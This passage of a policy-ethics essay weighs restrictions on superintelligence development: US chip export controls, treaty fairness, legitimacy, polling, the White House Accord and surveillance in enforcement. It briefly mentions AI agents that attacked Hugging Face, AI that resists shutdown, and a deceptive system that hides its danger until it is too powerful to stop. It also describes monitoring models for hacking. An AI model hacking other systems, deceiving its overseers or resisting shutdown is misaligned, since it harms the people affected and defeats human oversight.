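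Under the US export rules described in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide a company headquartered in China or another restricted country with more computing power than roughly 760 H100 chips. They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers there are. If the recipient is American, however, monthly reports are enough. The United States chose the five countries because it thinks chips sent there may end up in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

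If two identical data centres stood on the same street in Malaysia, one American and one Malaysian, only the American one could receive chips without a licence. An American official could defend this difference on the grounds that American courts can punish an American company that lies in its reports. But then a Malaysian company that accepted the same reports, inspections and penalties should get the same treatment. The new rule moves away from this by abolishing a programme that let vetted foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

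Malaysia has objected on roughly these grounds. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that the trade minister complained that Malaysia was supposed to enforce the rule without knowing who had bought the chips, and asked Washington for the buyers' names. Another minister had already promised to comply. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a bank's worst-case estimate, circulating the same week, that the controls would lower Malaysia's growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. That is a little under $1 billion in an economy of around $500 billion.

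Indonesia's digital minister said that her country was a friend of the United States, was nonaligned and used the chips lawfully (The Jakarta Post, *RI defends position, ready to discuss US chip curbs*, 2026). In CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, Habib Abiyan Dzakwan, a researcher at the Centre for Strategic and International Studies in Jakarta, described a more practical burden on investors, who once had to follow only Indonesian rules and must now follow American ones as well. He also suggested that Indonesia study its own import data to answer American suspicions. That would be useful, but it leaves the suspected country to prove its innocence.

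Nozick's principle fits these countries fairly well. Most Malaysian data centres probably serve lawful customers, and the United States restricts them all because it can't tell which ones don't. The objection that a country may refuse to sell to anyone it likes, and so owes a disappointed buyer nothing, is less convincing for the most advanced AI chips than for cars. A buyer refused American cars could go to Japan, but American companies design the most advanced chips and few others can match them. The cheapest way to compensate Malaysia would be to remove most of the disadvantage by deciding licences quickly and providing the names that the trade minister requested.

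China's complaint is different because China is the target. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. If the United States were restricting China because frontier AI might escape human control, China could reply that American developers are taking the same risk, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. An American official would have to argue instead that China would use AI for repression or war. That might justify export controls, but it is an argument for staying ahead of China, and the risk of losing control of AI would not obviously be lower if American companies raced ahead.

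Governments have meanwhile begun to form rival groups. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners, including India and Singapore, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. India joined although it had stayed outside the nuclear bargain. Singapore joined too, but the new chip rule almost immediately named it as a diversion risk. China objected to closed and exclusive groupings and said that AI should benefit all humanity. It has its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 37 mostly poorer members include Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, compares the two groups to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but notes that the American one is only a non-binding declaration and that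 some countries belong to both.

In these exchanges, the Malaysian and Indonesian governments asked for chips, investment and clear rules, not for permission to build superintelligence. That makes their complaints easier to address, because a treaty could give them most of what they want without loosening any limit on dangerous development.

### Remedies

The most direct way to share the burden fairly is to prohibit everyone from training above the same cap, so that nobody can complain that the rule spares a rival. Those who trained large models before the cap would still have an advantage. Deleting those models would remove it, but everyone would lose useful systems for the sake of equality. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is hard to see whom it would help. Sharing the models would be better, at least where wider access is safe.

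The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent than the nuclear treaty. Poorer countries got ten more years to comply with its main limits. India and China still stayed out until 1990, when richer countries agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs, and both then joined. India has refused for more than half a century to sign the unequal nuclear treaty, but it soon accepted an environmental one in which the inequality favoured poorer countries. A halt on superintelligence would have to rely more on money and access, because it couldn't give some countries ten extra years when one country building superintelligence might be enough to cause the disaster.

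**Shared benefits** are easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will reach superintelligence first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could promise now that whichever gets there first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the gains. Each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

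That reasoning depends on both sides having a chance of winning. Malawi has almost no chance, so it has little to offer in exchange for a guaranteed share. Its claim must rest on justice, since a project that endangers Malawians should also benefit them. A treaty could make the benefits harder to withdraw by paying a levy on advanced chips into a fund that the leading countries didn't control. The disappointments over Article VI are a reason to prefer automatic payments to promises of good faith.

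Compensation for states needs the same limits as compensation for companies. Nozick would pay nothing to a man who planned something dangerous only so that others would pay him to drop it. Similarly, paying countries to abandon superintelligence projects would give them a reason to start some. A treaty should instead compensate countries for the ordinary benefits they lose because of the restriction, such as those of a delayed data centre that would have served local hospitals. Countries that never threatened anyone would then qualify on the same terms as those that did.

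Expiry dates would give the weaker countries some power to insist that the stronger ones keep their promises. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the non-nuclear states gave up their best opportunity to make renewal depend on disarmament. But an expiry date for a halt on superintelligence would be dangerous if the technology were still unsafe, and it would favor the countries best placed to restart development. It would be safer to let the stronger countries' privileges expire and keep the prohibition in force. The American and Chinese vetoes, for example, could lapse after ten years unless most of the other members voted to renew them.

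## Who has the authority to impose restrictions

A restriction can be wise and its burdens fairly shared even if whoever imposed it had no right to do so. Letting a treaty's members vote on whether to renew the American and Chinese vetoes would make the treaty fairer, but its defenders would still have to explain why any group of governments may decide what everyone else builds.

A retired traffic engineer might work out the safest speed for his street, put up a sign and send fines to drivers who exceed it. His limit may be better than the council's, but nobody owes him the money. Similarly, hackers who fear extinction might seize the world's largest data centres and let the owners back in only if they follow a list of safety rules. The rules might match a sensible licensing law word for word, and people could be glad of the result but still deny that the hackers had any right to govern them.

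In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane (2006) define a legitimate institution as one that has the right to rule. The engineer and the hackers lack this right. When an institution has it, its officials are justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and other people have a reason to comply whether or not they like a particular rule. Legitimacy differs from acceptance, because people can believe that a ruler has a right he doesn't have. It also differs from justice. For example, Druzin and colleagues recount that California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of them was presumably mistaken, but both had the authority to decide.

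Buchanan and Keohane give two reasons for not requiring justice as well. People disagree too much about what justice requires, and making the world more just takes working institutions, which wouldn't exist if everyone withheld support until they were perfect.

### Majorities and basic freedoms

Within one country, the usual source of authority is democracy. The case for it, which the philosophers Jeremy Waldron and Thomas Christiano have developed in different ways, applies to AI like this:

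1. People disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much danger is worth accepting.
2. They need a common policy anyway, because nobody can live under a private one.
3. Giving everyone an equal say is the fairest way to choose it.
4. The losers therefore have a reason to obey the result, even if they still think it mistaken.

Expertise alone doesn't give anyone authority over others. David Estlund's reply to people who claim power because they know more is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same question applies to a safety researcher who is sure that AI will kill everyone and to a chief executive who is sure that it won't.

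Liberals reply that a majority may not vote away basic freedoms. Christiano accepts a version of this limit. He holds that a vote has authority because it treats people publicly as equals, so a majority that voted to silence some of them would destroy the basis of its own authority. Waldron objects that people also disagree about which freedoms are basic, and that judges who overrule a legislature are a smaller group that also settles the matter by voting.

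Much of the dispute over AI doesn't depend on who is right about judges. A licence for large training runs or a compute cap is economic regulation of a kind democracies routinely impose, so an ordinary majority can authorise it. A ban on research into algorithms restricts what people may study and publish, so an ordinary majority seems insufficient. A legislature might require a larger majority, let courts review the ban and make it expire unless renewed.

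A majority also has to act through the right body. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. An official who used an old product safety statute to halt frontier AI would probably lose in court, and would deserve to lose no matter how dangerous the technology was.

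### What the polls show

No national legislature has voted for a halt, so supporters often cite opinion polls. The most detailed is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which is on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for a ban. A year later, Data for Progress polled voters on the Sanders–Casar bill, and Common Dreams reported the results in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

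Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans support independent safety standards for AI companies. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the answers on pace, and 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* gives the sample. The table also includes the Associated Press and NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

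| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults (±2.2 points) | How should developers proceed with "superhuman AI"? | 64% never, or only once it is confirmed safe and controllable (30% never); 16% by normal business processes or as fast as possible |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Do you support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
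| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 1,202 US adults (±3.5 points) | What should happen to the development of powerful AI? | 30% pause and 47% slow down, to assess safety; 14% keep the present pace; 5% speed up |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for a pause was 68% in a Data for Progress poll and 30% in a Quinnipiac poll taken the same month. The main reason for the gap is probably that Data for Progress asked a yes-or-no question, while Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, which was the most popular answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Support also depends on how the AI is described. The Sanders–Casar bill covers systems that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down, and few people would defend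 a machine that resists shutdown.

People also support positions that conflict. Nearly three-quarters of Bryson Gillette's respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so more than a third must have supported both. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading in innovation, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. When safety and competition with China conflict, a legislator has to decide what to do without guidance from the poll.

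Even a perfect poll would not authorise a ban. The people who answered had no power to decide, saw at most a brief outline of the arguments on each side and took no responsibility for details such as where to set the threshold or what to do with a university that exceeds it. An American poll also doesn't measure what people want in other countries, such as Malawi. Polls do seriously weaken the claim that restriction is the project of an unelected elite, and they give legislators a good reason to hold a vote. They carry less weight in the case of a research ban, because liberal limits on what a majority may impose apply to a majority of 68% as much as to one of 51%.

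### By what right does a company decide?

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Common Dreams, Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, considers present models low-risk but puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. An outsider may well ask who gave Anthropic permission to take that risk.

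The company's best answer is that it needs no authority because it isn't ruling anybody. It makes a legal product, and people don't normally have to be appointed before they do something legal. That is a good answer for a bakery, but it is much less convincing when the dispute is over whether the product endangers other people, because the company would then be judging its own case. John Locke thought that avoiding this was one of the main reasons to have a government. The profits at stake make an AI company an especially poor judge. Public trust would not give the company any more right to decide for other people, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

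Companies can also argue that elected governments have considered restrictions and mostly declined to impose them. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill. This gives American companies some defense against objections from Americans, whose representatives had the chance to stop them, but none against objections from people abroad, who are also at risk and had no vote. Legal permission also doesn't make an act right. A director who privately expects a 10% chance of catastrophe should worry about it even if the law allows her company to continue.

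A company needs no authority to stop its own work, but an agreement between companies to restrain themselves is harder to justify. Competitors who jointly limit what they produce are doing what a cartel does, and customers and smaller rivals have no say in it. American engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would be unsafe. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, reasoning that Congress, not the profession, should decide whether competition was too dangerous. Frontier developers who wanted to slow down together could fairly ask Congress for an exemption from antitrust law. If they also cut off cloud services or chips to anyone who refused to join, they would be governing the industry, and Estlund's question would apply to them.

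### The White House Accord

The most prominent attempt at organised restraint is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. As Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, it sets out four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems.
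- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor checks it again.
- A committee of independent board members oversees both sets of reports.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. The signatories have since added dates. By early December they had met officials and agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by then. The government's new Super Intelligence Force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Restrictions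 are unlikely to come from the Force, because its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead.

The Accord raises few questions of authority because it restricts so little. No signatory has to slow down or hold back a model. The auditor checks whether controls work as intended, which is useful, but a company could pass every audit while running a risk the public would never accept. The Accord therefore leaves the decision about acceptable risk with the companies.

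Authority would matter more if the Accord became law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering this, and the Accord's text allows for it. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion piece, objects that the six companies would then have written the rules for their competitors, who lack the staff and structures the rules assume. The worry is reasonable, but companies often help draft laws. A law has authority because elected legislators can hear from everyone else, change the draft and answer for the result. If officials made the Accord binding on the rest of the industry without that process, the smaller firms would have a good complaint.

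### When a state refuses

No legislature has authority over the whole world, so obligations between states usually rest on consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no duties for a state that hasn't agreed to it. Requiring consent protects weak countries from strong ones and lets each people decide for itself.

Requiring each state's consent works badly when one state's refusal endangers the rest. If every country but one stopped building superintelligence, the last could still cause the disaster. A strict rule of consent would let that country's government decide for the whole world, just as it would let a company decide for everyone else.

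International law has never required states to consent to every limit on them. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State, on the principle that no state may allow its territory to be used in ways that injure another's. A government that refused an AI treaty would still have this duty not to harm its neighbours. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the tribunal required serious injury and clear evidence of it, whereas the harm from superintelligence is a prediction.

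The UN Security Council is another possible authority, because UN members agree in advance to carry out its decisions. In 2004 it ordered every member, including the many without a seat on the Council, to stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It could in principle issue a similar order on superintelligence. But any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and they include the United States and China, so the Council could not bind the two countries that matter most against their will.

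Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses Christiano's view that states have moral discretion over which agreements to enter or refuse. One advantage of this discretion over a world parliament is that it avoids the unfairness of giving countries equal votes on matters in which they have unequal stakes, such as trade. This advantage is weaker for human extinction, in which everyone has much the same stake, though it still applies to the benefits of AI. A state with wide discretion to stay out of a trade agreement may still have very little discretion to endanger everyone outside its borders.

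Even so, the members of a treaty don't acquire a right to command a state that has refused to join. They can protect themselves without such a right, for example by refusing to export their chips. Using force against that state would need a separate justification.

### A standard for a treaty body

Buchanan and Keohane think state consent is a poor test of an international institution's legitimacy. Many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to give an institution, and requiring every state's agreement would give tyrannies a veto. A worldwide democracy isn't available either, because no world public debates its affairs together. They propose several conditions instead. The treaty body in the MIRI draft, which has an Executive Council and two vetoes, is a good case to apply them to.

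**Continuing consent from democracies** comes first. An institution is presumably illegitimate if democratic states that respect rights don't support it, though a few may stay out. On this view, China's agreement would be indispensable in practice but would add nothing to the body's right to rule, which would have to come from democracies such as the United States, India, Japan and Germany. The consent must also be reasonably free. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak country freely joins the World Trade Organization when staying out would be ruinous. The same doubt applies to a small democracy that joins the AI treaty to avoid losing its supply of chips.

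**Minimal moral acceptability** means that the institution doesn't persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence. A limit on training runs violates none of these, but enforcing it could, if inspectors threatened researchers or an attack killed people near a data centre. Buchanan and Keohane also warn against "duty dumping", or assigning a duty to an institution merely because it is able to carry it out. So the treaty body would not become illegitimate just because it could have supplied poor countries with medical AI and didn't.

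**Comparative benefit** means that the institution provides something people couldn't get otherwise, and that no feasible alternative would do much better. Practical facts therefore matter again. The institution would lose its claim to obedience if secret projects carried on regardless, or if national licensing would remove nearly all of the danger. Success would also be hard to recognise. Anyone can check whether trade has grown, but a decade without superintelligence might show only that it was harder to build than people had feared.

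The draft does worst on **institutional integrity**, the requirement that an institution do what it claims to do. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if its procedures predictably undermine its own goals. The United States and China are the countries most likely to build superintelligence, and each could veto the technical body's decisions, including a finding that its own laboratories had broken the rules. The International Monetary Fund had a milder form of this fault in the 1990s, when it relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons. A simple fix would be to deny each country a veto over findings about itself.

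The remaining conditions concern **information and revision**. Outsiders must be able to find out what the institution does, hear its reasons, and challenge its goals as well as its performance. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let a buyer's mechanic look at the car. An AI treaty body would have a reason for secrecy that the dealer lacks, since explaining why a training method is dangerous might teach people to use it. It could still publish the number of sites inspected and applications refused, and let independent experts see the rest in confidence.

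But even with publication, the research ban makes legitimacy harder to achieve, because legitimacy on this account depends on critics outside the institution who understand its work. The people best able to tell whether the body was exaggerating or overlooking the danger would be the researchers it had forbidden to work. A treaty with a research ban should therefore license some independent scientists to continue under supervision, and protect them from dismissal when they disagree with the body.

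Buchanan and Keohane don't treat their three substantive conditions as strictly necessary. An institution that fails one may still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, life without it would be grim, and it is able and willing to improve. Supporters of a halt will cite the risk of extinction to meet this test, but the treaty's opponents dispute both how likely extinction is and whether milder measures would prevent it. Buchanan and Keohane also designed their standard for institutions that generally don't use coercive force, so a body that could authorise attacks on data centres would have to meet a higher one.

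### Do states already have a duty to restrict AI?

Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to regulate AI from the right to life, and they think governments have in effect already promised to act. If so, governments would not need a new agreement. Druzin and colleagues rely on this older law because none of the recent measures they review, including the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, deals with the risk of extinction.

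The right to life is a good starting point for the argument. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee declared that the duty to protect life covers reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. The weakest step is the claim that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. The principle developed in environmental law, and international courts have been reluctant to call it a general rule. A World Trade Organization panel declined to decide its status in a 2006 dispute over genetically modified crops, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice said only that a precautionary approach may be relevant to interpreting a treaty on a shared river. Extending the principle to every uncertain threat to humanity requires an argument about what the law should be.

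Even if the argument succeeds, it supports less than a ban, because a state could meet a duty to regulate by licensing dangerous projects. Consent is also a problem again. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the right to life, but China has only signed it and so hasn't consented to be bound by it. And if a government neglects a duty to its own people, other governments don't automatically gain the right to perform it.

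### Can supporters win a ban in the wrong way?

A legislature with full authority might pass a ban because campaigners had manipulated the public. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have proposed a strategy that raises this worry. According to Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents*, the three philosophers argue that safety work that prevents small AI accidents may make a catastrophe more likely, because the public will never support a ban without accidents. On their view, it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban.

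Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone is morally permitted to greatly increase the chance of serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that doing so would work, because companies can describe a small accident as a fault they have fixed, a very large accident may come too late, and a deceptive system might cause no accidents until it was too powerful to stop.

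Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unemployment instead. If AI took over jobs quickly, workers in many countries might unite behind a ban on frontier research, which would also protect humanity from extinction. If jobs disappeared gradually, governments could buy off angry workers, and workers would be left blaming themselves. Supporters of a ban might therefore favour faster automation in the short run and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections and a basic income. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power. They argue that it is less bad than exploiting accidents because it is normally permissible for firms to replace workers with machines, in large part because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run.

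That defence doesn't work well for someone who speeds up automation to provoke a ban. A firm can point to the cheaper goods and new jobs that are supposed to follow, but this person means to stop the process partway, after the workers have suffered and before most of the benefits arrive.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that a plan that affects other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only in secret. This test applies to policies, not to every detail, so the police may keep a particular undercover operation secret if the public knows and accepts that they run such operations.

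Much campaigning can easily be done openly. After the attack on Hugging Face, anyone could say publicly that it showed the need for tighter control. A safety researcher can announce that she is leaving the field because her work mostly helps companies build faster. Campaigners can also ally openly with trade unions, and they would find a willing audience. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise both protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

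Letting preventable accidents happen fails because no campaign could survive announcing that its members had noticed a dangerous flaw and left it alone to frighten people. Opposing a basic income to make workers angrier also fails, because workers would hardly follow leaders who had admitted it. Sterri and Skjelbred's plan needs some people to speed up automation while others organise the backlash. They recognise the difficulty and leave open whether this could be done without becoming public and defeating itself.

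It is harder to say whether such a campaign would taint the ban. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 workers, many of them trapped behind a locked door, and reformers used the outrage to win new safety laws. Suppose one reformer had known about the door and kept quiet, hoping for a fire. He would have done something terrible, but the laws would have been sound, because the fire did show that locking factory doors could kill workers. But if safety researchers deliberately allowed an AI accident, voters would wrongly take it as evidence of what happens when people try to prevent accidents. A legislature that learned it had voted on false evidence should vote again.

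A ban passed in response to unemployment would have a different defect. Voters who wanted to save their jobs would have authorised limits on using AI at work, but perhaps not decades of control over research. Officials who then used the ban to prevent extinction would be pursuing a purpose the public had never approved. Buchanan and Keohane count this kind of gap between professed and actual goals against an institution. Support might also disappear once employment recovered, even if the danger remained.

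## Surveillance, force and concentrated power in enforcement

Even if a restriction on AI has a just aim and its makers have the authority to impose it, enforcing it might involve wrongs such as spying on people, giving too much power to one body, or killing someone. Similarly, a town may ban fireworks for good reasons and by a fair vote, and still do wrong if it searches every house each week to find them. Most of the people searched would own no fireworks, and they would lose privacy that the ban alone would not have taken from them.

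Supporters of restricting AI developers can't treat enforcement as a detail to settle later, because people wronged by it would still have a complaint even if the restriction succeeded.

### Watching chips and watching people

Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes what it would take to enforce limits like those in the MIRI draft. (He is Scher's co-author, not the Matthew Barnett who argues for faster AI.) Governments would move every large cluster of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, and would track new chips from the factory. This is feasible today because most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Inspectors would mostly deal with companies and would not have to enter homes.

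Even chip monitoring could threaten privacy. Data centres that train models also run them for customers, so inspectors would need to tell training from ordinary use without seeing too much. Barnett acknowledges that states that didn't trust the monitoring equipment might demand to see everything the chips were doing, which could include people's conversations with chatbots. As a last resort, they might switch the chips off. Governments therefore have a moral as well as a technical reason to pay for better monitoring equipment before they need it.

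Monitoring researchers is much more intrusive. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold back AI for more than a few months, and he suggests keeping track of researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. Researchers would have to account to officials for what they had been thinking about, even if they had done nothing wrong. Barnett points out that the interviews would be less useful if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. A government worried about this would be tempted to stop them from leaving.

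As algorithms improve, smaller clusters become dangerous and inspectors have to look at more of them, which shifts enforcement from large data centres towards people. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, then at the slower rate, 16 chips, the most that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, could train it in the same time after about eight years. At the faster rate, they could do so after a little over two years.

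Other advances would have a similar effect. If developers could train a dangerous model across many small clusters, governments might ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, which would mean monitoring a network that everyone uses. A finished model is also much easier to hide than the data centre that trained it, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on just a few, and that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

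Yudkowsky and Soares see the risk of invasive enforcement as a reason to act soon. Their online supplement *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?* argues that a ban would not need to be particularly invasive today, because cutting-edge AI needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. In ten years, a laptop might be enough if chips and algorithms keep improving. Governments that acted now could leave ordinary people alone, as they do when they control nuclear technology.

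They are right about ordinary people, but keeping laptops harmless would require banning research into algorithms, and governments would have to enforce the ban against researchers. The choice is then between close surveillance of some tens of thousands of people now and wider surveillance of millions later. The first is probably less bad, though it is hard on the researchers. People who work with nuclear secrets also accept vetting, but they agree to it when they take the job and can resign, whereas a researcher who quit would still know how to improve an algorithm. It would be fairer to make interviews a condition of using large clusters, and to require evidence of a crime before investigating anyone else.

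This gentler system would miss some violations, so its adequacy depends on how much certainty governments want. Carlsmith thinks a government that sincerely enforced a research ban at home could deter most people, as governments already do with research on chemical and biological weapons. It is far harder to be sure that a rival state has no secret programme. But inspecting a government's laboratories raises fewer moral problems than inspecting private lives, because a state's secrets matter less morally than a person's privacy. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

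### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) is the best-known philosophical argument for much more extensive policing. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

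The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, reproduces Bostrom's definitions. The hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* gives Bostrom's threshold for devastation as the death of 15% of humanity or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade.

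To show why this might require surveillance, Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The argument is:

1. A discovery could let one person destroy a city using materials found everywhere.
2. Among billions of people, some would do it whatever the punishment.
3. Secrecy, deterrence and controls on materials could not stop them all.
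4. Therefore only police who could catch people while they were preparing an attack could protect civilisation.

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, could not be deterred. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck, and AI alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. If the system cost $140 per person each year, covering the world would cost less than 1% of global output.

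Bostrom doesn't recommend building the surveillance system. He says the strength of the case for surveillance depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and that there are weighty arguments against surveillance. It could help a despot prevent rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try a better one. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accused Bostrom of offering a single remedy for every danger, but a commenter replied by quoting these qualifications. The reply is fair, though the qualifications do less to limit one part of Bostrom's argument. Because a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, he suggests the system may have to be built in advance and left mostly unused. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on.

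Bostrom's argument applies less directly to AI than it first seems to. He distinguishes discoveries that let almost anyone cause destruction from those that tempt a few powerful actors to cause it, and only the first kind clearly calls for constant surveillance of individuals. Frontier AI is currently the second kind, since only rich companies and states can build it. For such cases, Bostrom proposes better cooperation between states and doubts that watching citizens more closely would help. AI would become the first kind only if someone could build or run a dangerous system on a home computer, which limits on chips and algorithms are meant to prevent.

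The philosophical critics mostly object to the remedy. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argue that a threat is close and direct, whereas a risk can be distant and uncertain. Governments may suspend normal politics to meet a threat, and the emergency ends when the threat does. If they treat a risk the same way, the emergency need never end. Hobson and Corry also worry that a "global security elite" could pursue its own interests while claiming to protect humanity. This worry applies to a halt that two governments administer for decades, but it is a stronger objection to emergency powers than to a published cap on training that courts can review. *Democratising Risk*, an essay on how scholars study human extinction, uses the term "response risk" for the danger that the remedy does more harm than good, and notes many historical precedents for it.

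In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as a lottery. Ćirković thinks researchers could map which technologies lead to which, much as a mechanic knows how a car's parts fit together, and then avoid developing the dangerous ones. This favours restricting AI at its source over watching the whole population. But to map AI, researchers would have to predict what a new training method could do, and they often find that out only by trying it.

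Ćirković also fears that totalitarian surveillance would create more people who want to destroy civilisation. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. The mechanism is believable, though a novel isn't evidence of how often this happens. If oppression doubled the number of would-be destroyers, the police would have to catch a larger share of them to keep the danger the same.

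Nielsen doubts that avoiding destruction would be worth living under Big Brother, but asks whether someone could design surveillance that protects liberty. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about a typical citizen, yet has done him little harm. One obvious explanation is that Apple can't arrest him. His example therefore supports separating the people who collect information from those who can punish, and is less reassuring about a state that does both.

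### Approving AI and building it

Some ways of giving one body power over AI are more dangerous than others. The domestic regulator that Carlsmith favours would not own any powerful AI system itself, just as the Federal Aviation Administration does not build aircraft. He is much more worried about an authority that also builds the AI, such as a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, an international laboratory, or a government that gains overwhelming military power and imposes restrictions on everyone else.

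Such an authority could forbid rivals from building the technology that would let them resist it. If it abused its position, other countries might have no way to remove it, since it would control both the rules and the most powerful means of enforcing them. Carlsmith worries about this even with a coalition of democracies. Good elections at home would not protect people abroad, and a later government might not respect the elections.

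He thinks that international agreements tend towards this outcome because the great powers have no neutral regulator above them. Suppose an American company needed an international body to approve its next system. The company might have to reveal how the system worked, and the US government would expect any Chinese staff at that body to pass the secrets to Beijing. Governments could avoid the problem by sharing everything in one project, but this would put the technology under one authority. They could also stop approving new systems, but licensing would then amount to a halt on development.

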